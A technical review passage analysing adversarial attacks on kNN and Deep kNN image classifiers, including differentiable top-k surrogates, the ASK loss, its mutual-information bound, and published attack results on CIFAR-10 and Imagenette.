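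All these papers use their operators for training, and several train the features of a kNN classifier. Xie and colleagues reached 92.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, compared with 91.1% for kNN on the features of an ordinary pretrained network. They train with soft selection and predict with the standard kNN rule. An attacker who obtains such a classifier can therefore use its training loss as a differentiable stand-in for that rule.

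### The newest operators

Recent work has mostly made soft selection faster. *LapSum* (Struski, Bednarczyk et al., 2025) keeps the moving threshold but replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative distribution of the Laplace distribution, which is built from exponentials. This gives the threshold a closed formula, and the whole calculation takes time proportional to $n\log n$. *Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek et al., 2026) avoids sorting most of the scores and processes a million of them in 0.92 milliseconds on one GPU.

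*Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) also presents a method designed for speed. According to Antczak and colleagues, the method sets the threshold midway between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th scores, so the votes need not add up to $k$, and only those two scores receive gradient through the threshold.

In *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming*, Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues (2026) go through the examples one at a time and smooth each decision to take or skip one, using computation proportional to $nk$. The choice of smoothing matters to an attacker because the sparse versions return exactly the hard selection once the smoothing falls below a positive threshold, and the slope is then zero again. They can also give different answers when the same examples arrive in a different order. The version based on Shannon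 entropy avoids both problems.

Nobody appears to have published an attack that uses any of these operators against a kNN classifier. Antczak and colleagues use their operator to choose which pixels to change in an attack on an ordinary neural network. With 100 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, the attack fooled a ConvNeXt network 78.6% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the better of two rival methods.

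*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) comes closest to using a relaxed neighbour count in an attack on kNN votes. Its attack targets defences that rely on neighbour counts summed over a network's layers. It replaces the step function in each count with a Gaussian kernel and minimises the log-ratio between the true class and a target class. This log-ratio is close to the log-odds of soft assignment, and the kernel doesn't force the votes to add up to $k$.

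### kNN as an exact three-layer network

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, wanted to show which features drive a kNN prediction, and they too ran into the missing gradient. For two classes and odd $k=2q-1$, they rewrote the rule as a network with the same decision boundary. Its first layer has one linear unit for every pair of a positive example $x_i$ and a negative example $x_j$:

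$$z_{ij}=2(x_i-x_j)\cdot\Bigl(x-\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\Bigr)=\|x-x_j\|_2^2-\|x-x_i\|_2^2.$$

The second layer takes, for each $j$, the $q$-th largest $z_{ij}$ over the positive examples. The third takes the $q$-th smallest of those results over the negative examples. The output simplifies to

$$g(x)=\bigl(q\text{-th smallest }\|x-x_j\|_2^2\bigr)-\bigl(q\text{-th smallest }\|x-x_i\|_2^2\bigr).$$

A class wins the vote exactly when its $q$-th nearest example is closer than the other class's $q$-th nearest example, so $g$ is positive where kNN returns the positive class. With $k=3$ and class B as the positive class, $g$ is the function $g_2$ from the discussion of surrogate requirements.

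An attacker would get a surrogate with the correct decision boundary, a usable gradient and no temperature to tune. Bley and colleagues' tests give some evidence that the gradients are informative. They replaced features in the order their explanation ranked them and recorded how soon the label flipped, on a scale from −1 (at once) to 1 (never). On chest X-rays with $k=7$, their method scored 0.19, while SHAP, a standard explanation method, scored 0.85. But they didn't limit the size of the changes, so the scores don't measure attack strength.

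Built literally, the network is enormous. With 60,000 images split evenly between two classes, the first layer has 900 million units. That number grows with the product of the class sizes and doesn't depend on $k$, which enters only through the rank $q$. Writing a ranked maximum with ordinary maxima and minima is worse, because the direct formula takes a minimum over every set of $q$ examples. Among 30,000 examples there are 450 million such sets at $k=3$ and 4.5 trillion at $k=5$. (A sorting network would need far fewer operations.)

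A gradient attack doesn't need to build this network. It needs only the $n$ distances and the $q$-th smallest in each class, and the gradient is then $2(x_i-x_j)$ for the selected pair. The total number of units matters only if the whole network is passed to an exact solver.

The gradient still depends on a single pair, as it did with $g_2$. Bley and colleagues spread the credit in their explanations evenly over a band of ranks around $q$, and the widest band, from rank 1 to rank $k$, worked best. An attacker could similarly move an input in the direction from the mean of the $k$ nearest examples of its own class to the mean of the $k$ nearest from the other class.

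Ten classes are harder to handle because a class can win without a majority. If five neighbours of a handwritten 4 have the labels 4, 4, 9, 7 and 1, the 4s win with two votes. An attacker can use $g$ to compare one wrong class with all the others and detect when it has a majority, which guarantees an error. But this misses errors where a wrong class wins without a majority. DkNN is even harder to handle with $g$, because each layer ranks the examples differently.

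### Hard votes forwards, soft votes backwards

An attacker can also use the real kNN vote to calculate the loss and a soft version only to calculate the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation and used it against thermometer encoding. The straight-through estimator is the special case in which the backward pass treats the hard step as the identity function. They warn that the attack often needs more iterations because the gradients are slightly wrong. Even so, using the smooth version in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence.

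That advantage should be smaller for kNN. Thermometer encoding comes before a network, so a smooth encoding feeds the later layers values they would not normally receive. The kNN vote comes last, so there are no later layers to affect. With the hard forward pass, the attacker can still see which rival class is actually ahead and when to stop. But the hard pass doesn't keep the gradient from vanishing, because the gradient comes from the soft version.

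### Compared with soft assignment

The table compares the methods on the five-point example, with $T=0.25$ for methods that have a temperature. The slopes are of $-\log p$ at the clean input, except in the last row, which gives the slope of $g$ in units of squared distance.

| Stand-in | Role of $k$ | Work per step | Boundary (true: −0.70) | Slope at clean input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft assignment | none | $n$ | 0.24 | $3\times10^{-10}$ |
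| Imitation network | in the training targets | independent of $n$ and $k$ | 1.20 | 0.004 |
| Repeated softmax | $k$ rounds | $nk$ | −0.68 | 0.06 |
| Moving threshold | votes add up to $k$ | $n\log n$ or less | −0.69 | 0.37 |
| Exact network's output | exact for two classes | $n$ | −0.70 | 9.2 |

The slope column makes soft assignment look worse than it is. Switching from $-\log p$ to the log-odds raises its slope to 20, and the next three rows then have slopes between 3 and 37. The methods still differ in how accurately they reflect $k$, and the moving threshold seems to offer the best balance of accuracy and computation for an attacker facing many classes. On DkNN, with 75 neighbours and 60,000 stored images, the repeated softmax computes 4.5 million weights per layer at every step, while a threshold needs 60,000. Either method would need little computation if the attacker used only the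 closest few hundred reference points. It is unclear whether the better boundary would produce shorter perturbations on real images, because an attack that checks the real vote already recovers part of what soft assignment loses.

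## The adversarial soft kNN (ASK) loss

Soft assignment gives more weight to classes with more stored examples, and at a low temperature it lets one close example determine the outcome. Wang and colleagues introduced the adversarial soft kNN (ASK) loss in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2022. The loss uses the same number of reference points from every class and gives each class a single score. It is low when the true class has most of the total score.

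### One score per class

Let $R_c$ be the $K$ stored examples of class $c$ closest to the clean input $x$ in layer $\lambda$. With ten classes and $K=5$, there are 50 reference points, five of which share the input's label. The reference points stay fixed while the attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x'$. The attacker chooses $K$, which can differ from the $k$ used in the vote, though Wang and colleagues use 5 for both by default.

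The similarity between $x'$ and a reference point $z$ is either a cosine or a negative distance, divided by a temperature:

$$A(x',z)=\frac{\cos\bigl(f_\lambda(x'),f_\lambda(z)\bigr)}{T}\qquad\text{or}\qquad A(x',z)=-\frac{\|f_\lambda(x')-f_\lambda(z)\|_2}{T}.$$

A class similarity $S_c$ combines the $K$ values for class $c$ into one positive number. The loss for the layer is the negative logarithm of the true class's share:

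$$\ell_\lambda(x')=-\log\frac{S_y}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}S_c}.$$

If ten classes have equal scores, the share is 0.1 and the loss is $\log 10=2.30$. The formula also works on raw pixels, with $f_\lambda(x)=x$.

Both the 2021 version and the journal version print the cosine similarity with a minus sign, as $-\cos/T$. This must be a misprint, although the distance version does need the minus sign. Suppose the own-class reference points have a cosine of 0.9 with the input, the points of a single rival class have a cosine of 0.5, and $T=0.1$. With the printed sign, the loss is 4.02 even though the input is in its own class, and an attacker who raised the loss would move the input closer to that class. Without the minus sign, the loss is 0.018 and rises as the input moves away from its class. Wang and colleagues also write that minimising the loss pulls the input towards its own class, which is true only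 without the minus sign.

For a classifier that votes in several layers, the full objective is the weighted sum $\sum_\lambda\omega_\lambda\ell_\lambda$, with weights that add up to 1. DkNN adds up votes, and each layer can contribute at most $k$, while $\ell_\lambda$ has no upper bound. Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted layers with five votes each. One perturbation flips all five votes in one layer and none in the other, with own-class shares of 0.001 and 0.9. The vote is tied at five each, and the objective is 3.51. Another perturbation flips three votes in each layer, with an own-class share of 0.3 in both. The wrong class wins by six votes to four, but the objective is only 1.20.

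### Mean similarity or summed exponentials

Wang and colleagues use one class similarity to attack and another to defend:

$$S_c^{\text{attack}}=\exp\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{z\in R_c}A(x',z)\Bigr),\qquad S_c^{\text{defence}}=\sum_{z\in R_c}e^{A(x',z)}.$$

The defence form of the ASK loss is the soft nearest neighbour loss with a balanced set of reference points. Only the attack form compares classes instead of pairs of points, although Wang and colleagues give this as the difference between the ASK loss and the soft nearest neighbour loss.

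If all the reference points of a class are equally similar to the input, the class's defence score is exactly $K$ times its attack score. When this is true of every class, the factor $K$ cancels in the share and the two losses are equal. If the similarities within a class vary, its defence score is more than $K$ times its attack score, because a few close points contribute most of the sum.

The gradients show the difference more clearly. For the distance version, write $d_z$ for the distance from $x'$ to $z$ in the layer's feature space and $u_z$ for the unit vector pointing from $x'$ to $z$. Then

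$$\nabla\log S_c^{\text{attack}}=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{z\in R_c}u_z,\qquad \nabla\log S_c^{\text{defence}}=\frac1T\sum_{z\in R_c}\frac{e^{-d_z/T}}{\sum_{v\in R_c}e^{-d_v/T}}\,u_z.$$

In the attack form, every reference point of a class pulls equally hard at any distance, while in the defence form nearer points pull harder. Suppose a wrong class has one reference point 1 unit east of the input and another 3 units north. In the attack form, the combined pull is exactly north-east. At $T=1$, the defence form gives the nearer point 88% of the weight, so the combined pull is only 8 degrees north of east.

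At a very low temperature, the attack form therefore does not concentrate on a single nearest example, as soft assignment does. But it gives just as much weight to a reference point that is too far away to ever be among the k neighbours that vote.

The gradient of the whole loss combines these pulls. With $q_c=S_c/\sum_mS_m$ for the share of class $c$,

$$\nabla\ell_\lambda=\sum_{c\neq y}q_c\bigl(\nabla\log S_c-\nabla\log S_y\bigr).$$

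Each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its share. These shares add up to $1-p$, so the gradient shrinks toward zero at a safely classified input, as it does for soft assignment.

Cosine similarity changes the picture slightly. If $u$ and $u_z$ now stand for the features of $x'$ and $z$ scaled to unit length, the mean cosine is

$$\frac1K\sum_{z\in R_c}u\cdot u_z=u\cdot\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{z\in R_c}u_z\Bigr).$$

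The attack form of the loss therefore depends on the reference points of each class only through their average. In effect, the attacker builds a linear classifier for each input, with one weight vector per class, and runs an ordinary cross-entropy attack on it.

### The five-point example

Class B has only two examples, so the largest balanced choice is $K=2$. The reference points closest to the clean input are −1 and −3 for class A, and 1.5 and 1.6 for class B. For an input $x$ between −1 and 1.5, the mean distance to the A points is $x+2$ and the mean distance to the B points is $1.55-x$. With unsquared distance, the log-odds of the attack form are

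$$\log\frac{S_B}{S_A}=\frac{(x+2)-(1.55-x)}{T}=\frac{2x+0.45}{T}.$$

This is zero at $x=-0.225$ whatever the temperature. The true boundary of the 3-NN rule is at −0.7.

| $T$ | Boundary, attack form | Boundary, defence form | Slope of the attack-form loss at the clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.225 | 0.19 | 0.016 |
| 1 | −0.225 | −0.01 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −0.225 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20 | −0.225 | −0.21 | 0.05 |

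(The slopes are for a move to the right, since the distance to −1 has a kink at −1 itself.)

The defence form's boundary approaches the 1-NN boundary of 0.25 as the temperature falls and −0.225 as it rises. Both forms can get closer to −0.7 than soft assignment over all five points, whose boundary never falls below about −0.09. This is partly because both forms use the same number of reference points from each class, so class A isn't favoured at high temperatures just for having a third example.

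The value −0.225 is also halfway between 0.25, the boundary from comparing only the nearest example of each class, and −0.7, the boundary from comparing only the second-nearest. The attack form averages over both ranks, while the 3-NN vote depends only on the second-nearest examples.

### Is it a surrogate for the kNN error?

In the journal version, Wang and colleagues call the ASK loss "a differentiable surrogate of the expected kNN classification error" because it has the form of a cross-entropy with a temperature. They also cite the strength of their attack as evidence that the approximation is good. Neither reason shows how close the loss is to the error. A cross-entropy is a surrogate for the error of the classifier whose scores it uses, and the scores here are class similarities, whereas kNN classifies by votes. An attack can also be strong when the loss approximates the error poorly,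 as long as increasing the loss moves inputs towards misclassification.

For two classes and an odd $k$, the attack form with $K=k$ and unsquared distance approximates the kNN vote by comparing means instead of medians. As in Bley and colleagues' exact network, the vote compares the $(k+1)/2$-th smallest distance in each class, which is the median distance to that class's $k$ nearest examples. The attack form picks the class whose $k$ nearest examples have the smaller mean distance.

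The two agree for $k=1$, and they should usually agree when the distances within each class are spread fairly evenly. They can disagree when a few reference points are much closer or much farther than the rest. The table gives three cases with $k=K=5$ and $T=1$. In each case, the five nearest examples of the wrong class are all at the same distance. A loss above $\log 2=0.69$ means the wrong class has the higher score.

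| Own-class distances | Wrong-class distance | Real vote, own to wrong | Attack-form loss | Defence-form loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 5 to 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1, 1, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 2 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 2, 2, 2, 9, 9 | 3 | 3 to 2 | 1.95 | 0.48 |

The attack form gives the same loss to a unanimous correct vote and to a misclassification, and a much higher loss to the last input, which kNN labels correctly. The defence form handles the last input correctly because the two points at distance 9 have almost no effect on it, but it gives the misclassified input the lowest loss of all. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, since at $T=0.1$ the attack-form loss is about 0.00005 for the misclassified input and 18 for the last one.

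Balanced reference sets cause this problem only indirectly. When $K$ is at least $k$, the reference points include all the real neighbours of the clean input, because each of these ranks $k$-th or better within its own class. An attacker could therefore compute the vote from the same distances. The ASK loss discards the vote by scoring all $K$ points of every class, regardless of how many are among the $k$ nearest overall. In the first row, none of the five wrong-class points has a vote, but they carry as much weight in the loss as the five that do. As the input moves, stored examples outside the fixed reference sets can also start to vote.

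The practical effect may be small. If training has gathered each class into a compact cluster, the distances to its nearest members should be similar, so their mean will be close to their median. As with soft assignment, a fixed-budget attack may also succeed despite a misplaced boundary. When there are ten classes, the loss also pools the wrong ones, which has the drawback Robey describes. Wang and colleagues' targeted version avoids this by keeping only one wrong class in the denominator.

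### The mutual-information bound

Wang and colleagues also give the loss an interpretation from information theory. The mutual information between two random quantities measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

$$\mathrm{MI}(U;V)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}\Bigr].$$

It is zero if they are independent. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and learning which of ten equally likely classes an image belongs to is worth $\log 10=2.30$ nats. Let $X^+$ be the own-class reference data and $\ell$ the loss averaged over inputs. The proposition is

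$$\mathrm{MI}(X^+;x')\;\ge\;\log(C-1)-\ell.$$

For ten classes the constant is $\log 9=2.20$, so an average loss of 0.2 guarantees at least 2.0 nats. The bound is uninformative once the average loss reaches 2.20. For two classes the constant is zero, so the bound is uninformative at any loss.

The proof follows one in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which trains networks without labels. The network receives a context, such as a stretch of speech, and must pick its true continuation from $N$ candidates. The other $N-1$ candidates are independent random samples. The cross-entropy for this task, called the InfoNCE loss $\ell$, satisfies $\mathrm{MI}\ge\log N-\ell$.

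Wang and colleagues treat the true class's reference point as the continuation and the points from the other $C-1$ classes as the random samples. The ratio $r(z)=p(z\mid x')/p(z)$ measures how much more likely a reference point $z$ is once $x'$ is known. The proof has five steps.

1. Assume that $X^+$ comes from $p(\cdot\mid x')$ and that the other points $X_c$ come independently from $p(\cdot)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $X^+$ is the matching point is $r(X^+)/\bigl(r(X^+)+\sum_{c\neq y}r(X_c)\bigr)$.
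2. A cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, so the best possible class similarity is proportional to $r$. The actual loss is at least the loss with that choice.
3. Rewrite the best loss as $\mathbb E\log\bigl[1+\tfrac{1}{r(X^+)}\sum_{c\neq y}r(X_c)\bigr]$.
4. Each $r(X_c)$ has an average of 1 under $p(\cdot)$, so replace the sum by $C-1$.
5. Drop the 1 inside the logarithm, which can only lower the value. What remains is $\log(C-1)-\mathbb E\log r(X^+)$, and the last term is the mutual information.

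Wang and colleagues mark step 4 as an approximation that improves with more classes or more reference points. The logarithm is concave, so replacing a fluctuating sum by its average raises the expected value, but the proof requires a step that lowers it. The conclusion is still correct if the sampling assumptions hold. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove the InfoNCE bound with $\log N$ and no approximation. For ten candidates that gives $\log 10$, slightly better than $\log 9$.

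### Draws that are not independent

The sampling assumptions are harder to fix. The ASK loss takes wrong-class points from each of the other classes in turn, while the proof draws them from the same overall distribution as $X^+$, which would sometimes produce another point from the input's own class. This difference matters when some classes are rare. Suppose one class makes up 99% of the data, nine others share the rest, and the reference points are random members of their classes. The reference points then share information with the input only through its class, which carries just 0.08 nats on average. A network that separates the classes perfectly can bring the loss close to zero, and the proposition would then guarantee 2.20 nats of shared information.

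A simpler argument works when the classes are equally common and the reference points are random. The loss is a cross-entropy for guessing the class from $x'$, so it is at least the uncertainty about the class that remains once $x'$ is known, which is $\log C-\mathrm{MI}(y;x')$. Since $X^+$ reveals the class, $\mathrm{MI}(X^+;x')\ge\log C-\ell$ for any number of reference points per class. Wang and colleagues instead state in their appendix that $C-1$ becomes $K(C-1)$ when each class has $K$ points. For ten classes and $K=5$, the constant would be $\log 45=3.81$, but random reference points can never share more than 2.30 nats of information with the input, so the larger constant is wrong in this setting.

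The attack uses the nearest reference points rather than random ones, so they all depend on the same clean image. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, proved that InfoNCE is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information when samples are dependent. They also generated pairs of numbers in batches, with one random component shared across each batch, and the InfoNCE estimate exceeded the true value. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) warns that choosing hard samples naively may break the bound, and describes a restricted way of choosing them that keeps a valid but looser bound.

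Wang and colleagues respond to this in their 2021 version by arguing that random wrong-class points would give a loss no higher than the nearest ones, so a bound proved for random points also covers the nearest. But that bound requires $X^+$ to come from the same distribution as the random points, and the attack picks $X^+$ by proximity too.

A loss can be useful even if its bound doesn't hold. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the bound requires wrong candidates from a mixture of speakers, but van den Oord and colleagues' model recognised speech sounds slightly more accurately when the wrong candidates came from the same speaker (65.5%) than when they came from a mixture (64.6%).

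### A floor helps the defender more than the attacker

Even where the bound holds, it is only a lower bound on the mutual information. A low loss forces the mutual information to be high, but a high loss only weakens the bound. Wang and colleagues write that an attacker wants to minimise the mutual information, and that the loss must be at least $\log(C-1)$ if the attacker reduces it to zero. This follows from the proposition, but the attack works by raising the loss, and the bound does not guarantee that this lowers the mutual information.

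An attacker can push the loss as high as the distances allow without removing any information about the class. For example, if ten classes form tight, well-separated clusters, an attack could move every image of class 1 into cluster 2, every image of class 2 into cluster 3, and so on, with class 10 moving into cluster 1. The kNN rule would then always be wrong and the loss would be large. But anyone who knew the pattern could read the true class from $x'$ without error, so the input would still carry all 2.30 nats of information about the class.

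For the nearest reference points that the attack uses, the mutual information hardly changes. Each clean image determines its own nearest neighbours, so someone with the clean test set could match each altered image to its original and look up the neighbours. This works because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 cannot make two photographs identical if they differ by more than 16 steps in any pixel, as nearly all distinct photographs do. With 10,000 test images that all have different neighbours, the mutual information is $\log 10{,}000=9.21$ nats both before and after the attack, so the inequality holds but gives no information about the attack.

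The gap between 9.21 and 2.20 reflects a general limit of such bounds. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that InfoNCE is loose when the true information exceeds the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is likely for natural images. Ryu and colleagues show that InfoNCE also underestimates the true information when it is below that limit. If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. Their formula gives 1.62 bits with ten candidates.

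Wang and colleagues also use the proposition to explain why their attack should work even when the attacker doesn't know $k$ or which layers vote. They argue that an attack on any layer reduces the information that all the layers depend on. But the attack does not necessarily reduce this information, so experiments are needed to determine whether perturbations transfer.

The bound fits the defence better than the attack, because ASK training samples its reference points from each class instead of searching for the nearest. This is closer to the setting where the bound holds with $\log C$. With ten equally common classes and random reference points, an average loss of 0.2 on attacked inputs means that they retain at least 2.10 of the possible 2.30 nats about their class. Even so, retaining this information does not guarantee correct labels, as the rotated clusters show. Tschannen and colleagues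 built a more realistic example, an invertible network that takes half of an MNIST digit as input and loses no information about it. They trained the network to make the digits hard to classify, and a linear classifier did worse on its output than on raw pixels, where it reached roughly 85%.

A defender therefore gains more from the low loss itself than from the information it guarantees. A low loss means that the attacked input scores much higher with its own class's reference points than with any other class's, which usually favours the correct kNN vote. Ryu and colleagues reached a similar view of contrastive training in general, after they corrected InfoNCE to estimate mutual information accurately and found that networks did not learn better features.

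## The ASK attack and its measured strength

The ASK attack runs projected gradient descent on the attack form of the ASK loss, within an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it works as follows:

1. Find the $K$ stored examples of each class closest to the clean input, separately in each layer under attack. These reference points stay the same throughout.
2. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every pixel.
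3. Calculate the gradient of the weighted loss $\sum_\lambda\omega_\lambda\ell_\lambda$ with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step size $\kappa$, in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Clip every pixel to the valid brightness range and to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken 20 steps, then give the image to the real classifier.

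Step 5 of the published pseudocode has a misprint. It adds the random starting noise again on every pass, which could push the image far outside the perturbation budget, when it should clip the total change to the image. The main text instead describes an ordinary projection.

### Temperature, layer weights and cost

Wang and colleagues chose the temperature using the first batch of images and kept it for the rest. The best value was 0.03 for both layers they attacked, on both main datasets.

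The temperature matters less here than in soft assignment. When the attack targets one layer, changing the temperature scales every class's contribution to the gradient by the same factor, which doesn't affect a signed step. Otherwise, the temperature only changes the relative weights of the wrong classes. A low temperature concentrates the attack on the nearest one. Suppose the reference points of two wrong classes have mean cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 with the input. The closer class gets 28 times the weight of the other at a temperature of 0.03 and 1.4 times at 0.3, and the weights are almost equal at 30.

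This fits the sensitivity test, in which Wang and colleagues raised the temperature to 10, 100 and 1,000 times its best value. The attack was weaker at all three settings, by about the same amount, but still stronger than the two earlier attacks they compared it with. At a temperature of 0.3 the weights are already close to equal, so raising it further changes little.

When two layers vote, the attacker must also choose the layer weights $\omega_\lambda$. Wang and colleagues tuned these in the same way. They used equal weights on CIFAR-10 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

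The neighbour search is the main extra computation compared with PGD on a network. Wang and colleagues searched 20,000 training images for CIFAR-10 and 8,500 for Imagenette, with equal numbers from each class. They estimate that setup takes on the order of $Kn\log n$ operations for $n$ stored examples. Each query then takes about $K\log n$ operations with an index such as a ball tree, which groups nearby points together. The attack searches once per input, whereas Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack repeats its search as the input moves. Wang and colleagues report that their attack ran about 20 times faster than the two earlier ones.

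### The targeted version

A targeted attack drives the input towards one chosen class $t$. It replaces the sum over all wrong classes in the loss with $S_t$ alone:

$$\ell_\lambda^{\text{target}}=-\log\frac{S_y}{S_y+S_t}=\log\Bigl(1+\frac{S_t}{S_y}\Bigr).$$

The attacker can pick $t$ at random or by its average distance from the input. With only one wrong class in the formula, there are no weights to divide among wrong classes, so in a single layer the signed steps are the same at every temperature, apart from rounding.

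Wang and colleagues chose the target by distance and found that the targeted and untargeted attacks performed similarly on CIFAR-10, where the targeted one left accuracy 0.2 to 1.4 points higher. On Imagenette the targeted attack was clearly better in one case, reducing accuracy on the third block of layers to 29.4%, compared with 35.9% for the untargeted attack. The untargeted attack therefore failed on at least 6.5% of the images even though they were vulnerable within the budget. Robey's objection to pooling the wrong classes could explain these failures.

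A more thorough attacker would target each wrong class in turn and keep any attempt that succeeds. Sitawarin and Wagner recommend this as a strictly stronger version of their own attack, though this multiplies the running time by the number of wrong classes. Wang and colleagues report results for only one target per input.

### Comparison with earlier attacks

The main test used DkNN with $k=5$ on VGG16, a convolutional network with five blocks of layers. Wang and colleagues trained the network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4 brightness steps out of 255 and attacked it with a budget of 8. They took neighbour votes from the third and fourth blocks because these had the highest robust accuracy. For Imagenette they used ResNet18, another convolutional network, trained with a budget of 2.

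The baselines were Li and colleagues' imitation network and Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 radius attack. The table gives the percentage accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Data and similarity | Budget | Voting blocks | ASK | Imitation | Radius (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cosine | 8 | 3 | 35.1 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, cosine | 8 | 4 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
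| CIFAR-10, cosine | 8 | 3 and 4 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 54.85 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 8 | 3 | 32.21 | 56.55 | 54.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 8 | 4 | 34.46 | 53.9 | 49.15 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 8 | 3 and 4 | 39.26 | 57.15 | 54.65 |
| Imagenette | 8 | 3 | 34.4 | 58.8 | 51.4 |
| Imagenette | 8 | 4 | 26.7 | 44.9 | 56.5 |
| Imagenette | 8 | 3 and 4 | 34.5 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Imagenette | 4 | 3 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
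| Imagenette | 4 | 4 | 56.2 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| Imagenette | 4 | 3 and 4 | 60.2 | 70.2 | 68.1 |

The ASK attack was the strongest in every row. At a budget of 8, it beat the better of the two baselines by 13 to 24 points. On Imagenette at a budget of 4, the lead was 3 to 11 points, although Wang and colleagues' abstract reports an advantage of at least 13 points on both datasets.

The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, about ±0.2 points for the ASK attack. They come from 20 trials on the same trained network, so they do not show how much the results would vary between networks.

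Adding voting layers did not help the classifier much. Accuracy under attack was 36.7% with the fourth block alone and 40.1% with all five blocks. The highest accuracy for any combination tested at $k=5$ was 41.5%.

### How strong were the baselines?

Wang and colleagues limited every attack to 20 steps, although the radius attack normally runs for 400. They did tune the steepness of the radius attack's sigmoid for each test. When they extended the ASK attack to 100 steps, accuracy on the fourth block fell only from 36.7% to 35.96%. They didn't run the same check on the radius attack, which may have needed the extra steps more.

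The comparison also omits ordinary PGD on the network's own output, which ignores the neighbours. An earlier paper from the same group, *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (Wang, Chen and Hero, 2021), ran ten steps of this attack at a budget of 8 and tested the resulting images on DkNN, using the third and fourth blocks of VGG16 and Euclidean distance. With an ordinarily trained network, DkNN's accuracy fell from 91.78% to 0.06%, so a better attack would not have shown a measurable advantage. With an adversarially trained network, accuracy under attack was 46.66%.

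That 46.66% is lower than the accuracy under either kNN baseline attack with the same blocks, distance and budget (57.15% and 54.65%). The two papers probably used very similar networks, since both trained VGG16 with a budget of 4 and report almost the same accuracy for the network's own output under PGD (31.62% and 31.65%). If so, both baselines were weaker than an attack that ignored the kNN vote, and the ASK attack's real advantage in this setting was about 7 points, not 15. The comparison is rough because the number of stored examples may have differed.

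Nobody appears to have compared the ASK attack with Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 revision. Wang and colleagues' journal version, published two and a half years after that revision, does not cite it. The two attacks also have different goals, since the 2020 attack looks for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation. Sitawarin and Wagner restricted it to $\ell_2$ because gradient methods generally do poorly at finding the shortest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation.

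A fair comparison would need a version of the 2020 attack for a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget. That version might do well against a single voting layer. On MNIST, with features from an adversarially trained network, the 2020 attack fooled single-layer kNN with perturbations 22% shorter than the 2019 attack's, but only 8% shorter for DkNN. The 2020 attack's regular updates of the reference points could also be added to the ASK attack.

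### The effect of nearby reference points

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference points matters by drawing the wrong-class ones at random.

| Data | Voting blocks | Nearest points | Random wrong-class points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 and 4 | 41.0% | 49.4% |
| Imagenette | 3 | 34.4% | 47.5% |
| Imagenette | 4 | 26.7% | 30.8% |
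| Imagenette | 3 and 4 | 34.5% | 49.1% |

On the third block for CIFAR-10, using random points instead of nearby ones cut the attack's 23.8-point lead over the imitation network by 11.3 points. On the fourth block, it cut a 13.8-point lead by only 2.5 points, likely in part because a class forms a tighter cluster in the later block, so a random member lies in much the same direction as a nearby one. The rest of the lead must come from other differences between the attacks, such as the loss itself or the random start, which Wang and colleagues did not test separately.

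Using more wrong-class points also strengthens the attack, but the gain is small beyond three per class. With five own-class points on the fourth block, accuracy was 42.3% with one point from each wrong class, 36.9% with three and 35.9% with nine. A single nearby example may be an outlier in its class, and an average over three or more is less sensitive to outliers.

### Unknown k and unknown layers

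In the grey-box setting, a wrong guess about $k$ weakens the attack only slightly. Using votes from the third and fourth blocks, Wang and colleagues tried every combination of 15, 35, 55 and 75 for the classifier's $k$ and the attacker's $K$. The classifier's accuracy under attack stayed between 40.2% and 46.8%. It was highest with $K=15$ and $k=75$, and 41.57% with $K=75$ and $k=15$, so an attacker who doesn't know $k$ should guess high.

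Attacking the wrong layer is more costly. The next table gives DkNN's accuracy for each combination of attacked and voting blocks on CIFAR-10.

| Voting blocks | Attack on block 3 | Attack on block 4 | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.1% | 49.0% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 55.2% | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| 3 and 4 | 48.2% | 41.9% | 41.0% |

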